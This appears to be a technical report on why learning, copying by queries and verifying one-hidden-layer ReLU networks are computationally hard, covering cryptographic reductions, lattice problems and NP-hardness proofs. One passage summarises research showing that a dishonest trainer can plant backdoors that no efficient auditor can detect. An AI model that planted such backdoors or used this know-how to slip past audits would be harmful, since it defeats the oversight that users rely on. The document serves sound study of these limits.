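# The computational hardness of learning and auditing neural networks with one hidden layer

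## What it means to learn, and to audit, a network with one hidden layer

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. Training means adjusting the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of data. A network with one hidden layer has a single layer of these units, called neurons, between its input and output. With enough neurons, it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Because these networks are simple but can approximate so many functions, theorists often start with them when they ask what a computer can do with neural networks in a reasonable time.

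Much of what researchers have found is negative. Learning such a network from examples is, in the worst case, as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which modern cryptography rests. Deciding whether the network's output ever exceeds a given bound is also intractable, even for someone who knows every weight. These are separate results, because the learner and the auditor start with different information and have different goals.

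### The network and its linear regions

The nonlinear function in question is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A one-hidden-layer ReLU network with k neurons takes a list of d real numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_k·max(0, w_k·x + b_k).

Each w_j is a list of d weights, and w_j·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The number b_j is the neuron's bias, a_j is its output weight, and k is the width of the network. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) uses this formula. Some authors add a constant at the end, which makes no real difference, since a neuron with zero weights and a bias of 1 can supply that constant.

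Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) contain an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs and three neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The network computes the larger of its two inputs. At (3, 2), the neurons give 1, 2 and 0, so the output is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. At (1, 4), they give 0, 4 and 0, so the output is 0 + 4 − 0 = 4. At (−1, −5), they give 4, 0 and 5, so the output is 4 + 0 − 5 = −1.

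Each neuron cuts the input space in two. On the side where w_j·x + b_j is negative, the neuron contributes nothing. On the other side it is active and contributes a linear function. The cut is a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. In Bollig's network, the first neuron cuts along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and the second and third both cut along x₂ = 0. These two lines divide the plane into four wedges. Each wedge is called a linear region, because the same neurons are active throughout it and the network therefore reduces to one linear formula there. That formula is x₁ in the two wedges where x₁ is larger, and x₂ in the other two.

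The output has no visible crease along x₂ = 0, because the second and third neurons cancel each other's bend. Cancellation can also hide things. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, describe a three-neuron network with one input that forms a small bump. One version of it is

f(x) = max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3) − max(0, 2x − 5).

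The output is 0 for every x up to 2, rises to 0.5 at x = 2.5, and returns to 0 at x = 3. Beyond that the three terms cancel, so at x = 10 they give 8 + 7 − 15 = 0. With other weights, a network of three neurons can have a bump a millionth as wide, and larger output weights can make it arbitrarily tall, while the output stays flat everywhere else.

### Counting layers

Papers on this subject count depth differently. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) calls a network with one hidden layer "2-layer", while in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, Daniely and Granot (2021) call it "depth-two". In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) count only hidden layers, by which they mean nonlinear ones.

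Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, count the output layer as well as the hidden layers, and they put a ReLU on the output neuron unless they state otherwise. Their "depth-3" network therefore has two layers of neurons between input and output. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues list it as having three hidden layers because three of its layers are nonlinear. Bollig adds that much of the literature also counts the inputs as a layer, which would make the small maximum network above a three-layer network.

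Misreading how a paper counts layers can reverse its result. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers how hard it is to decide whether a network computes a convex function, one whose graph is bowl-shaped. A computer can decide this efficiently for "2-layer" networks, but the problem is hard for "3-layer" networks. A reader who took "2-layer" to mean two hidden layers would wrongly conclude that the problem is easy for networks with two hidden layers. From here on, layer counts include only hidden layers. "One hidden layer" and "depth two" both mean the formula given above, with no ReLU on the output.

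### Four questions about one network

Learning from examples means predicting a model's outputs on new inputs, using only a record of past inputs from the same source and the output the model produced for each. In the version that Li and colleagues study, each input is a list of independent draws from the standard bell curve (Gaussian inputs), each recorded output includes a little random noise, and the learner is scored by its average squared error on new inputs.

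A "no" here means that no efficient method turns such records into good predictions for every network in the class. The records may still contain enough information, and the obstacle is computing time. Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that even for very rich classes of functions, a modest number of examples is enough in principle if one has time to search through every candidate function. A "yes" would not guarantee that the learner finds every feature of the network. If the network's output is 0 except for a bump of modest height and a millionth wide, always predicting 0 has almost no average error, so the learner can succeed without detecting the bump.

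Learning is easier for someone who can choose the inputs, as anyone can with access to a model through a public interface. This is called learning from queries, or model extraction in the security literature. It is feasible because the network is linear within each region. In the maximum network, if x₂ is held at 1 and x₁ is raised from zero, the output stays at 1 until x₁ reaches 1 and then climbs. The slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are (0, 1) just before that point and (1, 0) just after it. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives (1, −1), which is exactly the weight list of the first neuron. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) identifies this local linearity as one of the key reasons efficient extraction works.

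Chen, Klivans and Meka gave an efficient algorithm that learns any network with one hidden layer from queries, so hiding the weights behind an interface does not prevent efficient copying. The algorithm guarantees a small average error under Gaussian inputs. It cannot guarantee agreement at every point, because finding a bump by queries alone takes a number of queries at least proportional to one over the bump's width. For deeper networks, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues showed that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn every network from queries beyond some fixed number of layers. Hiding the weights would then protect some of those networks from efficient copying.

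An auditor who holds the weights has nothing left to learn in either of these senses, because the weights already are a perfect predictor. The hardness of learning is therefore no obstacle to this auditor, at least not directly. The auditor still has to find out what the network does on inputs nobody has tried. Verification means determining whether the output stays within a bound on every input from a given set. Bollig has a second network of the same shape as the maximum network, with less tidy weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93), all within about 0.2 of the maximum. An auditor can work out from the weights, but not from these three values, that the error keeps growing. Where x₂ is the larger input, the output grows by only 0.9972 for each unit of x₂, so at (4, 1000) the network returns about 997.25.

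With one input, verification is easy. The output can bend only where some neuron switches on or off, so the auditor checks those points and the two ends of the interval. For the bump above, that means checking x = 2, 2.5 and 3. With hundreds of inputs, the boundaries where neurons switch cross one another and can create too many linear regions to list. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a closely related problem, deciding whether some permitted input leads to a permitted output, is hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* proves that verifying a bound on the output is also hard, for any bound and any set of inputs that includes a solid region, however small. These results rule out an efficient procedure that gives the right answer for every network. They leave open whether a particular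 network or family of networks is easy to check.

An audit can also cover where a model came from. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank can measure accuracy on applications it has held back, but it also wants to know whether the firm trained the model honestly or built in a backdoor, a hidden way to flip a decision by slightly altering an application. The auditor may only be able to query the model, or may also have the weights and training data.

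This question differs in kind from the bound question because either process could in principle produce the same weights. An auditor can at best guess the origin more often than chance, and a negative answer means that even this is impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under an assumption from complexity theory, that for one way of training one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, a dishonest trainer can produce models that no efficient auditor can tell from honest ones, even when given the weights and the data.

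### What "hard" means

This report uses "efficient" and "hard" in their technical senses. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Evaluating a network with k neurons and d inputs takes roughly k times d multiplications, so doubling both k and d quadruples the work. By contrast, testing a network at every corner of a 100-dimensional cube takes 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations, about 10³⁰, and each additional dimension doubles that number.

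Most hardness proofs work by reduction. They translate one problem into another, so that an efficient method for the second would yield an efficient method for the first. Servedio sketches a classic case. The first problem is to color the points of a graph with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. The second is to find a three-term DNF, a formula of the type "(these bits are all 1) or (those are) or (those others are)", that fits a list of labelled bit strings. The translation has one positive example for each point, with a 0 in that point's place and 1s elsewhere, and one negative example for each line, with 0s in the places of its two endpoints and 1s elsewhere.

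A triangle, for instance, gives the positive examples 011, 101 and 110 and the negative examples 001, 010 and 100. The formula "(x₂ and x₃) or (x₁ and x₃) or (x₁ and x₂)" fits all six, and each of its three parts corresponds to one color. In general, a fitting formula exists exactly when the graph can be colored with three colors. Finding a fitting formula is therefore at least as hard as coloring, because a method that always found one efficiently would also solve the coloring problem efficiently.

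Coloring is in the class NP, meaning that each "yes" answer has a short proof that anyone can check, in this case the coloring itself. "Does this network's output exceed 5 somewhere in the box?" is also in NP, because a single input where it does is a proof. The opposite question, "does the output stay at or below 5 throughout the box?", has short proofs for "no" answers, and problems of that sort form the class coNP. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and coNP-hard if it would give one for every problem in coNP. The two labels often describe the same difficulty, one for a question and the other for its opposite. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for networks only four neurons wide, it is NP-hard to decide whether some input gives output 0 and coNP-hard to decide whether the output always stays within a bound.

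NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. Unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently, no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but most instances may still be easy. Average-case hardness is the stronger claim that instances drawn at random from a stated source are hard. For example, finding a factor of a random whole number is usually easy, since half of them are even, but cryptographers believe that nearly all products of two large random primes are hard for ordinary computers to factor. A learning problem can involve both random inputs and a worst-case network, because a learner for a class must succeed on every network in it.

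The difficulty of learning also depends on what form the learner's output may take. A proper learner must output a member of the class it is learning, while an improper learner may output any efficiently computable predictor. The coloring argument applies only to proper learners. As Servedio explains, an improper learner can learn three-term formulas in polynomial time by rewriting them as longer formulas of another type. Daniely and Vardi observe that this flexibility makes it very difficult to prove improper learning hard by reduction from NP-hard problems, and that the known proofs rely on cryptographic or average-case assumptions instead. Hardness of improper learning is the relevant result for an auditor who wants predictions and does not care what form the predictor takes.

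Weak learning requires only a small improvement over predicting the network's average output whatever the input. That constant prediction has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the outputs. In the definition of Li and colleagues, a weak learner must reduce this error by one over some polynomial in the number of inputs. If the variance is 1 and there are 100 inputs, an improvement of 1/100² is enough, so an error of 0.9999 would count as success. If even weak learning is hard, no efficient method reliably does noticeably better than ignoring the input.

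Nearly all of these results are conditional. Servedio notes that if every problem in NP had an efficient algorithm, any reasonable class of functions could be learned efficiently, so a general hardness result for learning must assume at least that some problem in NP has no efficient algorithm. Li and colleagues make a stronger assumption, which cryptographers believe, that no efficient quantum algorithm solves a certain lattice problem. They prove that an efficient weak learner for one-hidden-layer networks, with Gaussian inputs and slightly noisy outputs, would yield such an algorithm. The conclusion that no such learner exists is as secure as the assumption about lattices.

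Beliefs of this kind could turn out to be false. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* derives some of its lower bounds on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the hypothesis is false, the derivations are still correct, but they no longer establish the bounds.

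## 1988 to 2016: learning is hard when the inputs may follow any distribution

### Fitting three neurons to data

The early hardness results for small networks were about proper learners. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network of three threshold neurons, each of which fires if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold. Two of the neurons read the same n input bits, and the third reads only their outputs. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds make the network reproduce every label in a given list of labelled bit strings is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. The problem is hard even when the number of examples is only proportional to n.

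Their reduction starts from set splitting. Given some items and some groups of those items, the problem is to decide whether the items can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains a whole group. They illustrate the reduction with three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each item becomes a negative example with a single 1 in that item's place (100, 010 and 001), and each group becomes a positive example with 1s in its members' places (110 and 011). The reduction also adds 000 as a positive example.

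The split into {1, 3} and {2} works here, and the weights come from it. The first neuron fires when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −½, and the second when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −½. Both fire on 000, 110 and 011. The first stays off on 100 and 001, and the second stays off on 010. An output neuron that fires exactly when both hidden neurons do gets all six labels right.

Conversely, any weights that fit the data give a valid split. Suppose a hidden neuron fires on 000 but stays off on both 100 and 010. Its threshold is then negative, and the weights of x₁ and x₂ are each at or below it. Their sum is therefore below the threshold, so the neuron also stays off on 110, which contradicts that example's positive label. The items for which one neuron stays off can therefore never include a whole group. Blum and Rivest added six examples on three extra inputs to force the output neuron to combine the hidden neurons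 in the way this argument requires.

These results concern finding weights for one particular shape of network, and an improper learner can sometimes avoid that search, as it can with three-term formulas. Blum and Rivest showed this for a related network, whose output neuron computes whether exactly one of the two hidden neurons fires. Fitting that network is also NP-complete if the inputs may take three values. But a hidden neuron fires when its weighted sum is positive, so whether exactly one fires depends only on the sign of the product of the two sums. That product is itself a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. A single threshold neuron that receives the pairwise products as extra inputs can therefore fit the same data, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

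Nobody knows whether a similar workaround exists for the original network. A threshold neuron fires on a halfspace of inputs, so the inputs on which several neurons all fire form an intersection of halfspaces. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, notes that researchers have found neither an efficient improper learner for intersections of two halfspaces when the inputs may follow any distribution, nor evidence that none exists.

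Later work sharpened the result on fitting weights but did not remove this limitation. In *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that finding weights that bring a network's total error below a given level is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most experts expect that problem to lie outside NP.

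### Turning a learner into a codebreaker

Ruling out improper learners takes a function that no efficient predictor of any form can guess. Kearns and Valiant (1989), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, found such functions in public-key cryptography. In a public-key cipher, the receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps secret the key that decrypts. Suppose that a class of functions contains the decryption function for every possible key, and that someone has an efficient weak learner for the class. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted bit w can then proceed as follows:

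1. She picks a random bit, encrypts it with the public key, and writes down the ciphertext with the bit as its label. She repeats this as often as the learner requires.
2. She runs the learner on these examples. Each label is the value of the decryption function on that ciphertext, and the decryption function belongs to the class, so the learner's guarantee applies.
3. The learner returns a predictor h that is right on fresh ciphertexts slightly more than half the time.
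4. She computes h(w) and takes the answer as her guess.

If h is right 51% of the time, it outputs 1 on encryptions of 1 two percentage points more often than on encryptions of 0. Cryptographers call a cipher secure only if no efficient procedure produces such a noticeable gap, so the learner cannot exist if the cipher is secure. The argument also covers improper learners, because the eavesdropper only has to run h and the form of h doesn't matter.

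Kearns and Valiant applied this to the RSA cipher, among others. Servedio uses RSA with exponent 3 at realistic sizes, but a small example can use the primes 5 and 11, whose product is 55. To encrypt a number, one cubes it and keeps the remainder on division by 55, so 2 becomes 8 and 7 becomes 13. If the learner's task is to recover the last bit of the original number, these give the labelled examples (8, 0) and (13, 1). The receiver knows the two primes and can use them to work out that raising to the 27th power undoes the cubing, so 8²⁷ leaves remainder 2. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known efficient algorithm for ordinary computers finds the decryption exponent from the product alone.

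Raising a number to a large power seems to take many steps in sequence, so a network would need many layers to do it. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by making the examples longer. Each example lists the ciphertext and its repeated squares, which for 8 are 8, 9, 26, 16 and 36. Anyone can compute this list from the ciphertext, so including it doesn't help an attacker. The decryption exponent is 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, so decryption now takes a single product of selected entries, and 8 × 9 × 16 × 36 leaves remainder 2. Networks of threshold neurons can compute such products with a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are. Kearns and Valiant therefore showed that these networks are hard to learn, but their construction used more than one hidden layer.

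Threshold networks with a constant number of layers remain hard to learn even when the learner may ask for the label of any input. Angluin and Kharitonov showed this in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, using ciphers that stay secure when attackers can have ciphertexts of their choice decrypted.

### Lattices and noisy equations

Extending this approach to one hidden layer required a cipher that is easier to decrypt. *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov, 2006) uses one from lattice cryptography. A lattice consists of all the integer combinations of some basis vectors. For example, the vectors (5, 8) and (8, 13), whose lengths are about 9.4 and 15.3, generate a lattice in the plane that also contains the much shorter vector 13·(5, 8) − 8·(8, 13) = (1, 0). Short vectors like this are easy to find in two dimensions, but all known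 methods for finding them become very slow in hundreds of dimensions.

GapSVP, the gap version of the shortest vector problem, only requires deciding whether the shortest non-zero vector in a given lattice is no longer than a given length t or longer than α·t, with the promise that one of the two holds. The difficulty depends heavily on the gap α. Li and colleagues note that the best-known polynomial-time method, the LLL algorithm of 1982, only handles gaps exponential in the dimension n. Cryptographers conjecture that no efficient algorithm, even a quantum one, handles any gap polynomial in n.

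This conjecture assumes more than NP-hardness results establish. Klivans and Sherstov point out that some lattice problems are NP-hard for small constant gaps. For gaps such as √n, they say some are unlikely to be NP-hard, because NP-hardness would contradict a widely held belief about complexity classes. The ciphers they use rely on the hardness of lattice problems with gaps of about n^1.5.

Learning with errors, or LWE, puts the difficulty into a form closer to machine learning. It is the whole-number ancestor of the Gaussian problem CLWE. Take two unknowns s₁ and s₂, work modulo 11 (keeping only remainders on division by 11), and suppose that

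2s₁ + 3s₂ = 7 and 5s₁ + s₂ = 5.

The second equation gives s₂ = 5 − 5s₁. Substituting this into the first gives 4 − 2s₁ = 7, so s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 7. With more unknowns the same elimination still works quickly.

Now let each right-hand side be off by −1, 0 or 1:

2s₁ + 3s₂ ≈ 8, 5s₁ + s₂ ≈ 5, s₁ + 6s₂ ≈ 2, 3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 2.

Solving the first two equations as if they were exact gives (9, 4) instead of the secret (4, 7), because an error of 1 in one equation changes both unknowns. If we allow for errors, the first two equations leave nine candidates, the third cuts these to four, and the fourth leaves only (4, 7). The four equations therefore determine the secret, but elimination no longer finds it, and trying every candidate is feasible only because there are 121 of them. In the cipher that Klivans and Sherstov use, the prime p lies between n² and 2n², so with 100 unknowns there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰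 candidates.

Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005 and built a cipher on it. The secret key is the list of unknowns, and the public key is a list of noisy equations. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations and, if the bit is 1, also adds p/2, rounded down, to the right-hand side.

Adding the first and third of the four equations above gives 3s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 10, which encrypts 0. Adding 5 to the right-hand side modulo 11 gives 3s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 4, which encrypts 1. The receiver knows that 3s₁ + 9s₂ is really 9 and subtracts this from each right-hand side, getting 1, which is close to 0, and 6, which is close to 5. Regev proved that any efficient way to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the shortest vector problem on every lattice, with the n^1.5 gap. Attacking random keys is therefore as hard as the worst case of the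 lattice problem, a guarantee that nobody has for factoring.

### Decryption with one hidden layer

A network receives the ciphertext as bits. Klivans and Sherstov observed that decryption depends on a single weighted sum S of those bits, with weights that come from the secret key. In the toy cipher, the four bits of the right-hand side have weights 1, 2, 4 and 8. The bits of the first coefficient have weights −4, −8, −5 and −10, found by multiplying 1, 2, 4 and 8 by s₁ = 4, reducing modulo 11 and negating. The bits of the second coefficient have weights −7, −3, −6 and −1. S is −10 for the encryption of 0 above and −16 for the encryption of 1.

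Decryption depends only on the remainder of S modulo 11, so the number line divides into alternating stripes. The ciphertext decrypts to 0 when S is within 2 of a multiple of 11, for instance from −13 to −9, and to 1 otherwise, for instance from −19 to −14. In the full cipher, S stays within a range of length less than p·n·log p. Each pair of neighbouring stripes takes up p units, so that range holds at most 2n·log p stripes.

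To write this as an intersection, Klivans and Sherstov made one test for each stripe that decrypts to 0. For the stripe from −13 to −9, the test is (S + 11)² > 4, which fails exactly on that stripe. The decrypted bit is 1 when all the tests succeed. Each test is quadratic in the ciphertext bits, so it does not yet describe a halfspace. Polynomially many halfspaces on the plain bits would not be enough, because the decryption function can compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) and their intersection cannot.

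Klivans and Sherstov solved this in much the same way as Kearns and Valiant, by adding to each example values that anyone can compute. They added the products of all pairs of bits as inputs, which makes each quadratic test linear, so that it defines a halfspace. Padding the examples with irrelevant inputs then makes the number of halfspaces small compared with the number of inputs.

The resulting theorem covers intersections of n^ε halfspaces over n input bits, for any constant ε > 0. An efficient algorithm that learned them under every input distribution, even weakly, would give an efficient algorithm for the unique shortest vector problem with a gap of about n^1.5. In this special case of the shortest vector problem, the lattice's shortest vector is shorter, by at least that factor, than every vector not parallel to it. The theorem uses an older cipher of Regev's. A companion result, for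 intersections of halfspaces with small integer weights, uses the LWE cipher and assumes that no efficient quantum algorithm solves the general shortest vector problem with a similar gap.

An intersection of halfspaces is already a threshold network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron checks whether the input lies in one halfspace, and the output neuron fires when all the hidden neurons do. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues independently derived a similar result for such networks from an earlier lattice cipher by Ajtai and Dwork, whose security rests on a stronger assumption.

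For ReLU neurons with a plain weighted sum as output, the stripes give a direct construction that does not need the products. S is always a whole number, so

max(0, S + 20) − max(0, S + 19) − max(0, S + 14) + max(0, S + 13)

equals 1 on the stripe from −19 to −14 and 0 at every whole number outside it. At S = −16 the terms give 4 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 1, and at S = −10 they give 10 − 9 − 4 + 3 = 0. For every ciphertext of the toy cipher, S lies between −44 and 10, a range with five stripes that decrypt to 1. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network with 12 inputs and 20 neurons therefore decrypts everything sent under this key. With 100 unknowns and a 14-bit prime, about 1,400 inputs and at most some 5,600 neurons are enough.

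The codebreaking argument also works for squared error. Always predicting ½ gives an error of ¼ on random encrypted bits. If a learner's predictor has an error of at most ¼ − δ, its average output on encryptions of 1 must exceed its average output on encryptions of 0 by at least 2δ. Even a weak learner for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks would therefore break the cipher if it worked for every input distribution. Decryption in Regev's cipher occasionally gives the wrong bit, but with suitable settings this is so rare that an efficient learner's training data would almost never contain a wrong label.

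### Random constraint problems

A second way to prove hardness uses random 3-SAT formulas instead of ciphers. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₅ is false, or x₇ is true", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies all of them. A random formula with many more clauses than variables almost certainly has no such assignment. Refuting random formulas means distinguishing them from formulas that do have one. In 2002 Uriel Feige conjectured that no efficient algorithm can do this when the number of clauses is a large constant times the number of variables.

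Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used a conjecture of this type to show hardness of learning in 2014. They turn each constraint into an input and let the hidden assignment determine the function to be learned. This function matches all the labels if a satisfying assignment exists, whereas the labels are random if the constraints are random. The test is to run the learner on half of the examples and score its predictor on the other half. A score clearly above 50% is likely only if a satisfying assignment exists, so an efficient learner could be used to tell the two cases apart. The examples need both positive and negative labels, because a sample with only positive ones would be trivial to predict.

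Their assumption was much stronger than Feige's. It covered other types of constraint and allowed far more constraints per variable, which makes refutation easier. They used it to show that learning intersections of halfspaces is hard when the number of halfspaces grows with n, however slowly. As Servedio recounts, Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer soon found an efficient refutation algorithm for the problem assumed to be hard, which proved the assumption false and left the hardness results unsupported.

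In 2016 Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used the same method with ordinary clauses of k variables each. They assumed that, for every power d, there is a clause length k at which random formulas with n^d clauses are hard to refute. This assumption was safer, but it gave hardness only when the number of halfspaces grows faster than log n. Daniely and Vardi later proved hardness for any growing number again, both for halfspaces and for hidden ReLU neurons, by assuming that certain local pseudorandom generators exist. These generators stretch a short random string into a longer random-looking one, and each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

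Tiegel considers that assumption less standard than the lattice ones. He proved hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows faster than log log N, where N is the number of inputs, assuming that the lattice problems take exponential time even on a quantum computer. His construction replaces the quadratic tests with higher-degree polynomials that each rule out many stripes at once. For a million inputs, √N is 1,000, log N is about 20 and log log N is about 4, though the theorems concern rates of growth, not particular sizes. In general, the proofs that cover the smallest networks have relied on stronger or less tested assumptions.

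### Inputs built to be hard

In all of these proofs, whoever designs the hard problem chooses the input distribution as well as the function. The inputs are ciphertexts or encoded constraints, sometimes with a list of products attached, and hardly any real data set looks like that. A learner that fails on encrypted bits might still do well on photographs or loan applications, so the proofs do not establish whether learning is hard under ordinary conditions. This limitation matters less when an adversary supplies the data, because anyone with the public key can produce hard examples with little computation.

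Whether a class of functions can be learned efficiently can depend on the input distribution. If the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, a learner can ignore a rule that applies only when 50 particular bits are all 1, just as it can ignore a very narrow bump. A designer who controls the distribution can make such strings common. Servedio gives an example where the difference can be proved without any assumption. A function is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. An efficient algorithm can weakly learn all monotone functions under uniformly random inputs, but any algorithm that does so under arbitrary distributions needs exponential time.

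Learning can be hard even with natural inputs. Servedio also describes a result of Moni Naor and Omer Reingold on networks of majority gates, a simple kind of threshold neuron, with five layers including the output gate. If factoring certain whole numbers is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn these networks, even from uniformly random inputs. By 2016 neither kind of result had settled the case of one hidden layer. According to Li and colleagues, the practical success of neural networks led researchers to study Gaussian inputs instead, where only the weights can be chosen to make the problem hard.

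## 2017 to 2022: checking a trained network is proved NP-hard

An auditor who has the network's weights does not need to learn from examples, but still has to deal with a very large number of possible inputs. In 2017 a group at Stanford University worked on this problem for software meant to prevent aircraft collisions.

### A question about every input

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It takes as input the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn. For example, it should never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Simulated flights can test only some of these situations.

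Given a network's weights, a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, the verification problem is to decide whether every input in the set produces a permitted output. Katz and colleagues described both sets by linear inequalities, such as "the distance is at most 500", and searched for a counterexample, meaning an input in the set whose output is not permitted. If there is none, the property holds.

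Many properties people want from a network do not fit this format. Bollig remarks that if we could write down exactly which pictures show a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise them. Robustness does fit, because an auditor can take one picture, allow each pixel to change by a small amount, and ask whether the label stays the same.

The obvious way to search for a counterexample is to split the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. Katz and colleagues use a network with one input x and two hidden neurons that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the output can exceed 0.5 when x is between −1 and 0. If only the second neuron is active, the output is x, which is at most 0. The other three cases are possible only at x = 0, where the output is 0, so the output cannot exceed 0.5. Each case involves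 only linear constraints, so linear programming settles it quickly. But k neurons give 2^k cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Reluplex, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, delays splitting neurons into cases. It represents each neuron by two numbers, its value before and after the ReLU, and lets them be temporarily inconsistent while it adjusts all the numbers to satisfy the inequalities. It then corrects the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if repeated corrections fail. Many neurons never needed a split, and Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, though a single query could take hours. Earlier specialised tools had only handled a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 neurons.

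### A proof with two gaps

Katz and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could avoid bad cases altogether, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete. The conclusion was right, but their proofs that the problem is in NP and that it is NP-hard each had a gap. Sälzer and Lange reworked the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), and their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, contains the details.

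To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues offered the counterexample itself as the short proof of a "yes" answer. But inputs are real numbers, and their argument did not rule out a network whose only counterexamples have far too many digits to serve as short proofs.

Sälzer and Lange used a different certificate, a list of which neurons are active. Given the list, the network is linear, so finding a counterexample becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The list also helps fill the gap in the original argument. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose values are fractions of polynomial length. Every network that has a counterexample therefore has one of polynomial length.

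The same argument gives an efficient algorithm when the number of neurons is fixed, so the hardness comes from letting that number grow. Checking a network with 10 neurons requires solving at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs it has.

For NP-hardness, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable becomes 1 − x. The clause "p or q or r" becomes

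1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. Adding up the clauses gives the total number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies them all.

This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values in between. If every input is ½, every literal (a variable or its negation) is also ½, so the three literals of a clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as satisfied. Setting every input to ½ would therefore "satisfy" every formula with three literals per clause, including those with no solution.

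Katz and colleagues anticipated this problem and added a check for each input. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny number ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They meant only values of x within ε of 0 or 1 to pass, but Sälzer and Lange point out that every x from 0 to 1 does. With ε = 0.1, for example, the result is 0.1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = ½, and both are acceptable. The halfway point is therefore still a false solution.

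Their repair is to require |x − ½| = ½, which holds only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues later published their own repair, which narrows the acceptable range to between ε/2 and ε, so that x = ½ fails. Another published proof, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, had a similar weakness. It treated all negative numbers as "false", but if a network adds 2 to −3 and −1, the first stays negative and the second becomes positive.

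### One hidden layer and one output

The checks in these constructions have outputs of their own, one for each variable, in addition to the output that counts clauses. Sälzer and Lange then found a way to put everything into a single output with a single hidden layer. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

F(x) = |x₁ − ½| + … + |x_n − ½| − max(0, 1 − L₁) − … − max(0, 1 − L_m),

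where L_j is the sum of the literals in clause j, with a negated variable written as 1 − x_i. Each input may be anything from 0 to 1, so the input set is the unit cube. Since |x − ½| equals max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x), the network needs 2n + m neurons.

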